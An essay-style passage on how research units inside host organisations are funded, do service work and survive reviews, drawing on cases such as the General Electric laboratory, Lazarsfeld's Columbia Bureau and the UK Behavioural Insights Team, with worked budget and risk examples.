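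Lepori and colleagues discuss two ways a country could change these incentives. One is to have grants cover full costs and donors pay for professorships, as in the United States. Successful units could then keep growing, but interests outside the university might increasingly steer their research. The other is to make departments compete for core research money, as in the United Kingdom, which would give them a reason to reward units that do research well. Research would then probably become concentrated in the departments that won.

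### Departments as customers

The best-known attempt to fund a whole country's applied research through something like internal charging began in Britain. Rothschild (1971), who headed the Central Policy Review Staff, a unit that advised the Cabinet, proposed it in *Government research and development*. Government already paid for much applied research through research councils, which chose what to support. Under his customer-contractor principle, a government department would specify the research it wanted, a contractor would do it if it could, and the department would pay. The Spectator (1971) said this already happened to some extent, and wanted the government to try it in some areas and keep it well away from others.

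Davies (2018) explains in *Rothschild reversed* that Rothschild applied the principle to research with a practical goal but not to basic research. His most contentious proposal was to move money from three research councils to the departments. Each department would also have a chief scientist to act as customer on its behalf, according to Parker (2016) in *The Rothschild report (1971) and the purpose of government-funded R&D*.

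Critics saw the principle as a threat to scientific freedom, and some people who liked it had doubts about how to apply it. The UK Parliament's *Government research and development* records a House of Lords debate of February 1972 in which one speaker praised existing examples of the principle at work but thought it would be difficult to fix the precise percentage of any council's work that it should cover.

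The government adopted a version of the plan, and it soon affected individual teams. In August 1973 The Spectator reported that university teams with long-term support from the Medical Research Council would have to sign contracts promising to lend some of their researchers to government departments' investigations when needed. The magazine thought this reasonable enough, but it meant that a team with secure funding could no longer be sure its researchers would be free for its own work.

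In biomedical research, the new system lasted less than ten years. The money went back to the Medical Research Council in 1981, against the general direction of national policy. The usual explanations are that the council was more competent and had more authority, and that commissioning biomedical research proved impractical. Davies finds some truth in these but thinks they are not enough. He argues that senior medical administrators acted together to let the council keep control in practice. This left the health department paying for research it did not really direct, and the two organisations solved the problem by dismantling the commissioning system. The principle survived in other fields. Fairclough, in *Science policy United Kingdom*, still described it as the basis of British policy on applied research as its twentieth anniversary in 1992 approached.

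If Davies is right, customers control the research they pay for only if they have people who know what to ask for and are willing to insist on it. A company that introduces internal charging could have the same problem, since a division with no research expertise may order only routine tests or approve whatever the unit suggests. Rothschild's exemption for basic research is also relevant to such a company, because few departments will order a new method that might be useful to somebody in five years, and a unit funded entirely by charges will struggle to develop one.

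### Central and divisional money in companies

Either headquarters or the divisions that make and sell products can pay for a company's research. Headquarters money is usually closer to core funding, and divisional money is closer to internal charging. In *R&D, organization structure, and the development of corporate technological knowledge*, Argyres and Silverman (2004) asked which arrangement leads to more influential inventions. They expected central research to do better because it makes coordination between divisions easier and helps researchers search more widely for ideas.

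One study classed research as more or less central according to who controlled its budget, and judged the influence of a company's patents by how later patents cited them. Companies with central research produced patents with larger and broader impact. This does not prove that central funding caused the difference, since a company that wants broad research will probably also choose to pay for it centrally.

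*Organizational Change and the Dynamics of Innovation* (Argyres, Rios and Silverman, 2019) followed 96 large companies as the source of their research funding changed. The researchers used a trade association's annual survey from 1991 to 2000 to find what fraction of each company's research budget came from headquarters, and they mapped which of its inventors had shared a patent. When headquarters paid a larger fraction, more of the company's inventors later became connected to one another. Companies with better-connected inventors then produced patents that drew on a broader range of technology and had broader influence.

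The new connections accounted for only about 13% to 18% of the relationship between budgets and patents, and the rest is unexplained. To the researchers' surprise, a shift towards divisional funding had little effect on either the connections or the patents, possibly because colleagues who have worked together keep doing so after the budget moves. Argyres and colleagues state that they could not establish causation for any of these findings.

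Patents are a poor measure of a unit whose main products are tests and reports, so the proposed mechanism is more relevant to such a unit than the size of the effect. Argyres and colleagues suppose that researchers attend to whoever controls the budget because they want their projects funded and their careers to advance. A laboratory that depends on one division will therefore tend to look for that division's problems, even if nobody tells it to ignore the rest of the company. Funding from headquarters may lead it to look more widely, but also leaves it dependent on one office.

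### How concentrated the money is

A unit can measure how far its budget depends on a few payers with an index that adds the squares of the payers' shares. The index is 1 when there is a single payer, and it falls as the number of payers grows and their contributions become more equal.

Take an invented unit that gets 60% of its money from its host, 25% from a public research funder and 15% from a foundation. Its index is:

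0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.36 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 = 0.445

Suppose that the director spends two years applying for grants, and that the shares become 40%, 30% and 30%:

0.40² + 0.30² + 0.30² = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.34

With three payers, the index can't fall below 0.333, so the second budget is nearly as evenly spread as it could be. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal payers that would produce the same index, which here rises from about 2.2 to about 2.9. If the host stopped paying, the unit would now lose 40% of its income instead of 60%. Each additional funder also adds paperwork, because it wants its own applications and reports.

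But the index does not reflect how payers are related. If three divisions of one company buy work from its laboratory and provide 40%, 30% and 30% of its funding, the index is still 0.34, although a chief executive who freezes spending can stop all three payments on the same day. If the director counts the company as one payer, the index is 1.

The index also measures only money. Suppose the foundation pays the invented unit 60%, the public funder 25% and the host 15%. The index is again 0.445. The host pays the least, but it still controls the unit's posts, data and permission to raise funds. If it refuses to open a post, the unit cannot spend the foundation's money for that post. The host can stop all of the unit's work, including the 85% that others fund, much as the University of Oxford stopped its Future of Humanity Institute from hiring and fundraising. A director who calculates the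 index should therefore note beside each payer's share when its commitment ends and what it can refuse besides money.

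## Doing service work for the host and still doing research

A host is less likely to close a research unit's posts or cut off its data if the host's own staff would miss the unit. They are most likely to miss it if it regularly does service work for them, such as testing, advice, data analysis or reports that the host needs. A manager who uses the unit's forecasts, for example, can explain their value to a finance director without mentioning research. The same manager will often give the unit useful records and a practical problem that researchers elsewhere haven't noticed.

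Service work also takes time away from research. Somebody is waiting for the answer to every request, but usually nobody outside the unit notices when its own research slips by a month. A unit that always handles the most urgent request first can therefore stop doing research without deciding to. The General Electric Research Laboratory did a lot of work on request, mostly for its host, and so did Columbia University's Bureau of Applied Social Research, mostly for outsiders. Both still produced research that became famous.

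### Willis Whitney's laboratory at General Electric

General Electric (GE) already had laboratories for testing materials when it opened a research laboratory in Schenectady, New York, in December 1900. Until then, according to *General Electric Opens Research Laboratory* (Davies, 2023), it had bought research from independent inventors. GE announced that the new laboratory would do only original research. Wise (2024), in *The Old GE, 1886-1986*, calls this a bit misleading, because the main purpose was to get patents that would protect the light-bulb business. Light bulbs earned GE up to 40 cents of profit per dollar of sales, far more than its other products, but its share of the light-bulb market had fallen from over 80% to about 40% by 1900. European inventors were also making metal filaments, the glowing part of the bulb, that worked better and lasted longer than GE's carbon ones.

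The laboratory therefore started with a problem that its host badly wanted solved, but it produced few practical results in its first five years. Its first director, Willis Whitney, a chemist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made a more efficient carbon filament, but metal filaments soon made it obsolete. He doubted that such a cost-conscious company would go on paying for long-term research. Davies reports that Whitney justified the laboratory's existence by having its staff help GE's engineers with production problems, which brought visible returns. The laboratory later also manufactured specialised products, including X-ray and radio tubes, on such a scale that GE created a commercial department in 1916 to sell them.

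To recruit good scientists, Whitney had to promise them something other than factory problems. The physicist William Coolidge turned down several offers before Whitney promised, in 1905, that he could spend half his time on research of his own choosing. Wise writes that Coolidge never used this time. But Whitney, quoted in Suits's *Willis Rodney Whitney* (1960), remembered Coolidge working devotedly for a while on his old subject, how solutions conduct electricity at high temperatures, and then giving his apparatus to MIT because he wanted to spend all his time on other research. On either account, the protected half of his time soon went to the host's problem. Coolidge may simply have found tungsten more interesting, or this may have been what Emerson calls "cost reduction", in which the weaker party comes to want what the stronger one wants. The two would have looked much the same to his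 colleagues.

In 1906 Coolidge began working on tungsten, which is normally brittle. To learn how to shape it, he visited the wire mills in GE's Schenectady factory and copper and brass works in Connecticut. He then spent years finding the right order and conditions for heating, hammering, rolling and drawing the metal. By 1908 he could produce a continuous flexible wire, and in 1910 GE began selling lamps with the new filament. An academic physicist might have had the same idea, but would have found it harder to learn from wire-makers or to spend two years turning a method into a manufacturing process.

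Whitney managed the chemist Irving Langmuir, who joined in 1909, differently. After several years of following his own interests, Langmuir told Whitney he was having fun but didn't know what good it was to the company. Whitney replied, "that's not your worry, that's mine", and assured him that somebody would make out a budget. Langmuir later said that for years he never wrote a report, and that he never attended a meeting about expenses. One thing he studied was why light bulbs blacken with use. He concluded that filling the bulb with an inert gas would work better than improving the vacuum, and the wider research won him the Nobel Prize in 1932.

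Suits admits that Whitney did not give everyone this much freedom. Other staff did write reports, and Whitney searched them for results that GE could patent. They could publish once GE's lawyers had secured any patents, as long as they also kept inventing. Suits was director of the same laboratory when he wrote this memoir, and he took Langmuir's recollections from a speech at a ceremony honouring Whitney, so both accounts probably show Whitney at his best. Even so, it seems clear that Whitney protected a few exceptional people by dealing with the company himself, while many of their colleagues did work whose value was easier to explain.

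In 1920 GE sold $57 million worth of light bulbs and made a $13 million profit on them, about 40% of its total profit. How much of this the laboratory earned is debatable. After a court settlement broke up GE's secret light-bulb cartel in 1911, the company held off competitors mainly with Coolidge's and Langmuir's patents. But GE also relied on a tungsten patent it had bought from two Austrian inventors, and a judge who had upheld Coolidge's patent later changed his mind about it. Much of the laboratory's value to GE therefore lay in excluding rivals, which is not what Langmuir thought he was working on. Researchers in other units may also find that their host values their work for reasons they would not have chosen.

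Past usefulness also affected how freely the laboratory could spend its money. Wise, then a historian employed by GE, reported in his article *Science at General Electric* that before the Second World War the laboratory raised about three-quarters of its budget from GE's operating departments and the rest from headquarters. Each year Laurence Hawkins, the laboratory's executive engineer, asked every department for a contribution. Lighting and X-ray had gained so much from earlier work that they usually paid with no conditions. Their money was close to core funding, although it came through internal charging. Other departments paid only for specific projects, and some paid nothing.

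A department that had not helped pay for a piece of research could still buy a useful invention from the laboratory later, at a price that recovered the cost of the research. Outsiders couldn't check that cost, and the laboratory often added the costs of old projects it had not yet written off, which its staff called "dead horses". In the 1930s one of its engineers invented a silent mercury wall switch. The manager of the Small Apparatus Department thought the price too high and told one of his own engineers to reinvent the switch. The engineer failed, and the department bought the switch a couple of years later. By then GE had lost valuable time in the market because of a dispute over an internal charge.

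By 1945 the laboratory had 630 employees, of whom 160 were trained scientists or engineers. In Wise's summary, the historian Kendall Birr gave four reasons for its success: independence and solid funding from GE's leaders, outstanding recruits, a willingness to do development, troubleshooting and testing as well as research, and the luck of belonging to a rich company with many kinds of business. We can't tell from one successful laboratory which of these mattered most. In an excerpt from *Research and Dr. Langmuir*, Hawkins insisted that research at GE was exploration of the unknown, and that testing and development were something else. His definition may have been right, but he spent much of his career collecting money from departments that wanted both kinds of work.

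### Paul Lazarsfeld's Bureau at Columbia

The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld had to raise money for his research as well as do it. In 1925 he founded his first institute in Vienna, where he and his friends did scores of small studies, mostly for businesses. Barton (1979), in *Paul Lazarsfeld and Applied Social Research*, writes that Lazarsfeld wanted new research methods to help bring radical social change, but had to start by studying how people bought soap. After moving to the United States, he directed a large radio study, which the Rockefeller Foundation funded from 1937. The foundation transferred the grant from Princeton to Columbia University in 1939, and in 1944 Lazarsfeld's group became the Bureau of Applied Social Research.

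The Bureau belonged to Columbia but depended on outside money. According to Simonson and Archer's *The Bureau of Applied Social Research*, it did research, trained graduate students and tried to earn enough to stay open and employ the émigrés and women who did much of the work. Frank Stanton, a broadcasting executive who sat on its board, recalled in an oral history from Columbia University Libraries (2006) that Lazarsfeld always thought he could get more money somewhere, and would combine it with what he had until he could pay for the study he wanted to do. Stanton said the Rockefeller grant became "almost seed money".

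This way of working made it hard to separate contract work from scholarship. Lazarsfeld's study of the 1940 presidential election, for example, grew out of a planned evaluation of the US Department of Agriculture's radio programmes for farmers. According to Sills (1987), in *Paul F. Lazarsfeld*, he simply wanted to do a panel study, in which researchers interview the same people several times. His work on radio had given him a good reason. An ordinary survey might find that a programme's listeners share its opinions, but it cannot show whether the programme persuaded them or they tuned in because they already agreed. Repeated interviews can show which came first. The evaluation of farm radio therefore raised a much more general question about persuasion, which he could study through an election.

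Lazarsfeld did something similar with opinion polls, which clients had used mainly to find out how many people liked a programme. By analysing several answers together, he and his colleagues could estimate how radio affected listeners' attitudes. Researchers at the Bureau also developed the focused interview, as SNAC's *Columbia University. Bureau of Applied Social Research* records. Methods are especially worth taking from service work, because a client can own the answer to a question and still have no reason to object when the unit reuses the method.

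Simonson and Archer credit women at the Bureau with writing or contributing to four classic books during the 1940s: *The People's Choice*, *Voting*, *Mass Persuasion* and *Personal Influence*. Some of these women went on to doctorates, but had little hope of a university post above lecturer. Others went into advertising and market research. In 1983 the directors of social research at the three largest American television networks were all former students of Lazarsfeld. By the mid-1970s the Bureau had an annual budget of more than $1 million and employed over 100 people at any one time, half of them full time.

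Some staff at the Bureau complained about the tedium of testing advertisements for laxatives and the sexism of the hierarchy, and felt that Lazarsfeld had drawn them into his own projects. In the 1970s and 1980s, critics argued that he and the Bureau had made the study of mass media too narrow by concentrating on short-term effects and working too closely with marketers. It is hard to tell how far clients caused this, because Lazarsfeld was interested in how people make decisions long before Columbia hired him, and advertisers were among the few organisations willing to pay for research on it.

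Columbia itself gave the Bureau little money, and its offices were always temporary. In 1977, a year after Lazarsfeld died, the university withdrew its support and the Bureau closed. Its library went to Columbia's new Center for the Social Sciences. The Center's stated purposes, Barton noted, were almost identical to those Lazarsfeld had set for his own institutes, so Columbia apparently still wanted this kind of research.

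Sills and Barton were both Lazarsfeld's former students, and neither gives a full account of Columbia's reasons. But the comparison with GE suggests one weakness in the Bureau's position. A manager in GE's Lighting department could tell headquarters what the laboratory had done for light bulbs. An advertiser or a government department could be just as satisfied with the Bureau, but had no part in dividing Columbia's budget. Outside contracts kept the Bureau open for decades, but few people inside the university came to need it. A unit funded by outside contracts should therefore do at least some work that its host would miss.

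### Embedded researchers in British health care and local government

Whitney and Lazarsfeld were exceptional people with long careers, and most embedded researchers have neither a Nobel laureate working nearby nor ten years to wait for results. Vindrola-Padros and colleagues describe more ordinary work. Ten of the 17 articles in their review come from the UK, and half of those are about health care. The recurring tasks in these articles are mostly modest: explaining what published research means for a particular service, evaluating attempts to improve it, reporting back at regular meetings, and teaching staff to do evaluations themselves. A researcher attached to an initiative in an English local authority gathered evidence for it, designed its evaluation and helped with funding applications. Another, working in schools, did informal tasks to gain people's trust.

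The review does not measure which of these tasks staff valued most. It describes delivering findings quickly as one goal of embedded research, and argues that researchers who know a host well can make their work more relevant to its staff. It also recommends regular meetings, so that people hear about progress while a project is still running and feel that the problem and its solution are theirs. Researchers can point out good practice as well as problems, which presumably makes them more welcome. However, most of this evidence comes from the researchers themselves, who had reason to remember the tasks that went well.

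A researcher can be helpful and popular within the host organisation without producing any research. Marshall and colleagues found that British health schemes often emphasised embedding researchers more than producing knowledge jointly with staff, and that this joint work was sometimes hard to find at all. In Kent, as described earlier, the council made its embedded post permanent only after retitling it "facilitator".

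Service work can also harm researchers' careers. Universities and health organisations have different requirements for promotion. The British articles in the review warn that these are not always compatible, and that most universities' reward systems may give little credit for embedded work. A researcher who spends a year writing reports for a hospital may have no papers to show a university, but if they spend it on papers, the hospital's managers may wonder what they are paying for. The review describes this as a risk and does not count how many people it held back. It advises embedded researchers, including those with no university post, to stay in regular contact with academics because this keeps their work rigorous and their knowledge up to date.

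There is even less evidence about why embedded posts end. The local-authority researcher reported that changes in policy, staff or organisation could disrupt the work, whatever its quality. An Australian article in the same review argued that a post lasts longer if the host pays for it, since the researcher then has time to build relationships. The EPPI Centre's reviewers found that early changes were small, so some posts probably lapse because a new manager has to decide on renewal before there is much to judge, and does not know what would be lost. A list of who uses the researcher's work, and for what, would help that manager more than a list of publications.

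### How requests use up research time

Successful service work can quickly take over a research unit's time. In an invented example, a hospital has an analysis unit with ten researchers. After holidays, illness and training, each works 44 weeks a year, so the unit has 440 working weeks. Other departments send it 60 requests a year, each taking one person four weeks. The requests use 240 weeks, or about 55% of the total, and leave 200 for research.

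The departments like the results and tell their colleagues, so requests grow by a quarter each year. After *n* years of growth, the unit needs 240 × 1.25*ⁿ* weeks to answer them.

| Years of growth | Requests | Weeks needed | Weeks left for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 240 | 200 |
| 1 | 75 | 300 | 140 |
| 2 | 94 | 375 | 65 |
| 3 | 117 | 469 | None (29 weeks short) |

Research time falls faster than service work grows. In the first year of growth, service work increases by 25% and research time drops by 30%. In the second year, research time drops by more than half. The unit can still answer every request in both years, so a director who only checks whether reports go out on time will see nothing wrong. But by the end of the second year, each researcher has only six or seven weeks left for research, probably scattered between deadlines.

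The result also depends heavily on how long each request takes. If follow-up questions about the report bring the average to five weeks, the unit starts with 300 weeks of service work and runs out of time a year earlier. A director should therefore record the hours spent on each request, including preparatory meetings and later corrections, before promising anyone a share of the year for research.

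### Which requests to accept, and how many

Vindrola-Padros and colleagues recommend that researchers and hosts agree at the start on the researcher's role, the kinds of study it includes, how long studies should take and how feedback will work. Such an agreement makes it easier to refuse a request without offending the person who made it. It should also specify who chooses between two departments that want the researcher's time in the same week.

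The most useful requests for a research unit are those that bring data it could not otherwise get, or that several departments are likely to make in slightly different forms. When a department wants the same table every month with new numbers, it is usually worth teaching the department to produce the table itself once the method works. Many embedded researchers already do this and call it capacity building. But the unit should keep some of this routine work, because a department that needs nothing from the unit will not defend it. The unit also needs spare time for requests that cannot wait or be passed to someone else, such as a safety test before a company releases a product or an AI model.

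It is better to limit service work by weeks than by number of requests, since one large request can take as long as ten small ones. If the invented unit refuses to spend more than its original 240 weeks on service work, after three years of growth it will have to turn down 57 of 117 requests, or nearly half. It could then lose much of the goodwill it has earned, particularly if the refusals seem arbitrary. The sponsor, or a small committee of the departments that use the unit, could rank the requests, so that a disappointed manager has to argue with other managers rather than with the unit. This would give the host more influence over what the unit works on, so the committee should have no say over the remaining 200 weeks.

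Those 200 weeks can be shared among everyone or given to a few people. Whitney promised Coolidge half his time for research and gave Langmuir nearly all of his. Giving a few people this much time suits research that needs long periods of concentration, but it also creates two classes of staff, and those who test the laxative advertisements will notice that they are in the lower one. Rotating the protected time, perhaps yearly, would be fairer, but it would interrupt some projects just as they became interesting.

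Charging departments may reduce the number of casual requests, or pay for extra people to answer them. To handle 117 requests and keep 200 weeks for research, the invented unit would need 669 working weeks, or just over 15 researchers instead of ten. The quarrel over the mercury switch suggests that the price should cover only the work ordered, and that the customer should be able to check it. A unit that charges this way cannot add the cost of its own research to the bill, so it needs core funding for that research.

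### Turning a request into a research question

The best way to protect research time is to choose requests that can serve both the host and the research. At GE, a request for a better lubricant for the bearings in electricity meters partly inspired Langmuir and Katharine Blodgett's research on how films one molecule thick behave. To find such requests, a researcher can ask what conditions would have to hold for the answer to apply elsewhere, and whether the data for the original request could test them.

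Suppose a manager in the invented hospital asks whether a new discharge form has shortened patients' stays on one ward. The unit could compare average stays before and after the change and send a report within four weeks, but this would not show whether the form helped or stays were getting shorter anyway. If the hospital plans to introduce the form on eight more wards, the unit can suggest doing so one ward at a time, in random order. It could then compare wards that have the form with wards still waiting for it over the same months. This would give the manager a better answer and the researchers a result that other hospitals can use. The manager would lose little, since the hospital could not have trained every ward on the same day.

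The unit has to propose this before the hospital introduces the form everywhere, so it needs to hear about plans early. Researchers often hear about them through regular service work. The unit should also get the simple comparison to the manager on time. A client that paid for an evaluation of farm radio could reasonably complain if it received only a book about voters.

If the unit's charter does not already let the researchers keep the data and publish the results, they should ask for permission when they accept the request, before anyone knows what the results will be.

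## Passing budget rounds and formal reviews

A manager who relies on a unit's forecasts knows how useful they are, but she rarely decides whether to fund the unit for another year. The people who do decide may know the unit mainly from its paperwork. In an annual budget round, they compare it, usually in a hurry, with everything else the host organisation could fund that year. In a scheduled review, a committee spends longer on the unit and recommends whether to continue, change or close it.

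A research unit often has to pass both budget rounds and formal reviews. Under Ohio State University's *Centers and Institutes Establishment, Operations and Assessment Guidelines*, the research office approves each centre's budget every year. New centres also have a two-year probation, with a fuller review in the second year than in the first, and established centres have a formal review about every five years. A centre that has just passed its review must still get its budget approved the following year. By then, the university may have less money or different priorities, even if the centre's research is as good as before.

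### Reviews at the University of California

Each of the University of California's ten campuses makes its own decisions about research units that belong to it alone. The university's *Organized Research Units* sets out system-wide rules for units that span several campuses, or a campus and a national laboratory.

Every year a multicampus unit reports to the system's Vice President for Research and Graduate Studies, or to the host campus's vice chancellor for research if the Vice President delegates the task. The report lists the faculty, students and staff involved, publications and intellectual property, grants and their sources, spending, and space. Almost all of this concerns what the unit has consumed or produced. The standard list does not include who used the research or what they did differently, so a director who wants reviewers to know has to add that information.

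A unit's term lasts five years, and the unit closes automatically at the end unless it asks for a review. If it asks, the review goes through these steps:

1. The unit writes a report on itself, similar to its founding proposal. The reviewers read it together with the last five annual reports.
2. Three committees of the Academic Senate, the body through which professors share in governing the university, examine the unit. The research policy committee leads, and the committees on budgets and graduate study take part. The Senate can instead delegate the review to the research committee at the host campus.
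3. The reviewers assess the unit's purpose, present work, funding record and plans, and whether it still meets the needs of its field. They also consider whether it should merge with a similar unit or close.
4. The director and the campuses can comment on the report. The director can also ask for an outside review if experts from elsewhere would add something useful.
5. The Vice President renews the unit, changes it or recommends to the President that it close.

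The reviewers are mostly professors at the same university. They know how to judge scholarship, but their own departments may want the unit's money or space. The rules reduce this conflict of interest a little by not making units compete with each other to survive a review.

The University of Texas System's *Organized Research Units* requires an ad hoc committee to review each unit at least every six years, after which the president of the institution decides. A committee formed for one unit can include people who know its field, while a standing committee sees many units and has a better idea of what is normal. According to UC Santa Barbara's *General ORU Information*, each research unit there has a permanent advisory committee, chaired by someone other than the unit's director, and the chair should meet the five-year reviewers. The reviewers can then learn from people who have watched the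 unit for longer.

The system-wide rules give 15 years as the typical life of a successful multicampus unit. The unit then faces a sunset review, in which it must justify its existence almost from scratch, and it can continue if the review is positive. Its proposal must describe what it has achieved in those 15 years and what would happen if it closed. If it wants to continue unchanged, it must also explain why no other arrangement within the university could do the same work.

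As at Santa Cruz, the availability of outside money cannot be the only reason to continue a unit. But the rule doesn't protect a unit with good research and few grants, because the reviewers also look at its funding record.

### The Behavioural Insights Team's two-year trial

The UK government created the Behavioural Insights Team, soon known as the Nudge Unit, in July 2010. The team worked in the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, and used research on how people make decisions to improve letters, forms and services. Its *Annual update 2010–11* (2011) lists three objectives for the team's first two years: to transform at least two major areas of policy, to spread understanding of its approach across government, and to achieve at least a tenfold return on its cost.

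The UK's Behavioural Insights Team had a sunset clause, so it would close after two years unless the government chose to keep it. Its director, David Halpern, told Freakonomics that governments are full of units that seemed a good idea and that nobody gets around to shutting down. He had thought the team had at best a 50/50 chance of succeeding as it did.

A steering board chaired by the Cabinet Secretary, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, agreed the team's priorities. A minister told the House of Commons that the same board would conduct the sunset review (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*). Its members knew the team's work well, but they would be judging the results of priorities they had chosen. Reviews by sponsors often have this problem, because sponsors may find it awkward to conclude that they backed the wrong thing.

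The team did not win over its colleagues at once. In the team's early days, the National Audit Office, which checks public spending for Parliament, found that departments assessing new rules had not yet consulted the team about alternatives to regulation (Research Live, *Behavioural Insight Team yet to win converts, finds NAO*). Halpern credits randomised trials with changing colleagues' minds. The team randomly assigned people to receive a new letter or the usual one and compared the results, which gave it much better evidence than most units can bring to a review.

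In summer 2012 a review found that the Behavioural Insights Team had met all three of its objectives. The team's *Annual update 2011-2012* (2012) reports savings of around 22 times the team's cost, and interventions that would save at least £300 million over the next five years. The government extended the team's work for the Cabinet Office by two years and let it charge other clients.

### How the team counted savings

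The update does not give the team's cost or the calculation behind either total, but it does give some of the component figures. Payment rates rose by 15 percentage points when letters told late taxpayers that most people in their town had already paid, and the team expected this to bring in £30 million a year once the tax authority used the new letters nationally. The Courts Service estimated that personalised text messages to people who owed court fines would save another £30 million a year. Together, these come to £300 million over five years, so the two trials alone could account for the forecast, although the team may have calculated it differently.

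Both sums depend on the whole country responding as the people in the trials did, and on the government making the change. The team wrote in 2012 that the Courts Service planned to use the messages across the country. Four years later, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2016), the minister Ben Gummer was still describing what the messages could raise "if rolled out nationally", so the forecast that had helped the team's reputation in 2012 had apparently not fully come true.

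Some of the tax money would have arrived anyway. In 2011 the team estimated that national use of its letters would bring forward over £160 million by about six weeks each year, in addition to the £30 million of extra revenue. If the government borrowed at 4%, getting £160 million six weeks early would be worth about £0.7 million. The team kept the two amounts separate in its update, but Gummer combined them when he credited the team with helping "to save or bring forward hundreds of millions of pounds". He also said the team did not track the cumulative effect of all its work.

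The target made a high return easier to reach because it compared savings only with the cost of the team. It left out the staff time departments spent designing trials and changing their letters, which a full account would include.

The figures became less precise once they left the team. The UK government's press release, *Government's nudge unit goes global*, described the £300 million both as savings identified since 2010 and as savings over the next five years. Halpern wrote on the Behavioural Insights Team's blog that he expected the savings by the end of the Parliament. The Centre for Public Impact later put the return on the team's cost at thirtyfold, and an account published by Nesta, an innovation charity, put it at more than a hundredfold. The Nesta account also admits that the team had not completely transformed whole policy areas, although this was one of the objectives the review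 found it had met.

### Critics of the results

Like the summary of savings, the team's loft insulation result looked less impressive in detail. In its 2012 update, the team reported that offering to clear people's lofts more than quadrupled the odds that they would install insulation. DECC, the government's energy department, published the details a year later in *Removing the hassle factor associated with loft insulation* (2013). It had sent out more than 72,000 leaflets in three London boroughs, and 28 households had installed insulation. Three were in the borough without loft clearance, and 16 and nine were in the two boroughs with it.

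Combining the two clearance offers gives about 4.3 times the rate of the borough without one, which is probably the result reported in the update. But one or two more installations in the comparison borough would have changed this figure greatly, and the boroughs might have differed for other reasons. DECC concluded that the numbers were too small for firm conclusions. A favourable account of a unit's work can easily persist despite such doubts. Collins (2025), in *Pulling apart a classic nudge story*, points out that Halpern still called the effects "striking" in his book, though he also mentioned the small numbers and the imperfect method.

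Other critics accept that some of the work succeeded but question how much it mattered. The Centre for Public Impact's *What has behavioural insights done for us* treats £300 million over five years as close to the most generous estimate, and argues that the hype far exceeded the reality. That is a fair criticism of claims about a revolution in government, but a weak argument against keeping a team of eight, which only has to be worth more than it costs.

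Mills and Whittle (2024), in *How 'nudge' happened*, argue that the team owed much of its success to the politics of the time. The government was cutting most departments' budgets by 10% to 30% and discouraging new regulation, so a cheap method that needed no new laws was welcome. In 2004, when Halpern worked for a previous government, the press was so hostile to a paper on similar ideas that the prime minister's press office distanced itself from it. Mills and Whittle rely heavily on participants' recollections, and they can't show how the team would have done without austerity. Still, their account suggests that passing the sunset review depended on offering what the government wanted that year as well as on the research.

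### From government team to company

The team's success soon led to its move out of government. In 2013 the Cabinet Office began looking for a commercial partner, a process that the UK government's *Government launches competition to find a commercial partner* describes as driven by staff. The UK government's *‘Nudge Unit’ forming mutual joint venture* (2014) announced Nesta as the partner. The government, the employees and Nesta each took roughly a third of the new company. Halpern told Prospect's *Inside the nudge unit* that the change "took the brake off", because other public bodies could commission the team much more easily.

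Nesta bought the whole company in December 2021 in a £15.4 million deal, according to Daily Research News' *Nesta Buys 'Nudge Unit' Behavioural Insights* (2021). Nesta's chief executive, Ravi Gurumurthy, reported that the team had by then grown from seven people to more than 250, with a turnover of over £20 million a year. The tenfold target probably helped to prepare the team for this move, because spending two years showing departments how much money it could save them also gave it a sales pitch.

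### Measures of a unit's worth

Few units can show savings as easily as a team that collects late taxes. Most combine several measures of performance, and a director under pressure can improve the figures for each without improving the work.

| Measure | What it can show | How a unit can game it | A useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Other researchers take the work seriously | Split one study into several papers, or count everything its members publish | Count only work that needed the unit |
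| Money raised | Outsiders will pay for the work | Count grants that its members would have won anyway, or chase money for work of little use to the host | Ask what the host spent to get each grant |
| Savings | The host got back more than it paid | Present forecasts as results, or leave out other departments' costs | Let the finance department count, and check again a year later |
| Decisions changed | Managers used the findings | Claim decisions that managers had already made, or recommend many trivial changes | Record what managers planned before they saw the findings |
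| Users' testimony | Colleagues would miss the unit | Choose the happiest users, or avoid findings that annoy people | Let the reviewers choose whom to ask |

Ohio State University deals with some of these problems. It is interested in joint papers between disciplines that a centre helped bring about, not a count of every paper by every member. It asks for a starting value as well as a target, so reviewers can see whether anything has changed. The research office also surveys some of the researchers involved with each established centre, independently of the director. But people who have given up on a centre may no longer be on the list of those involved, and their reasons for leaving would interest the reviewers.

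Selective reporting affects every measure in the table. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* notes that the Behavioural Insights Team has completed more than 1,000 projects, while its website lists 137 reports and 36 publications. Many of the missing projects may have been too small or confidential to publish, but an outsider can't tell how often the team's ideas failed. *Nudging transparent behavioural science and policy* (Maynard and Munafò, 2018) suggests registering a study's plan before it starts and publishing at least a summary of the results. Even a complete list of projects with one line on each outcome would help a review.

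A unit and its host should agree on measures before anyone knows which ones will make the unit look good. At Ohio State, a centre's director and the research office must agree on criteria and benchmarks before the centre starts work. The Behavioural Insights Team also had its target, a tenfold return, in advance, but such a target is unclear until someone decides whether forecasts count, how many years to cover, and whose costs to include. The unit and its host should settle those rules when they set the target.

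### Units that prevent rare harms

All these measures work badly for a unit whose main purpose is to stop something that hardly ever happens. Suppose, in an invented example, that a company faces a 1.0% chance each year of an accident that would cost it $1 billion. It pays $5 million a year for a safety unit, which reduces the chance to 0.4%. On average, the unit saves:

(0.010 − 0.004) × $1 billion = $6 million a year

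The unit is therefore worth $1 million a year more than it costs, and perhaps much more to a company that a $1 billion loss would bankrupt. But in most years the finance director sees $5 million spent with no visible result. After ten years the company has spent $50 million, and its record probably looks the same as it would have without the unit.

| Record after ten years | Probability without the unit | Probability with the unit |
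|---|---|---|
| No accident | 0.990¹⁰ = 90.4% | 0.996¹⁰ = 96.1% |
| At least one accident | 9.6% | 3.9% |

Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking it equally likely that the unit works as described or has no effect. The chance of ten years without an accident is 96.1% if the unit works and 90.4% if it has no effect, so an accident-free decade should raise her confidence in the unit from 50% to only about 51.5%. If there has been an accident, her confidence should fall to about 29%, a much larger change. She would need to see almost 500 years without an accident to favour the unit by 20 to 1.

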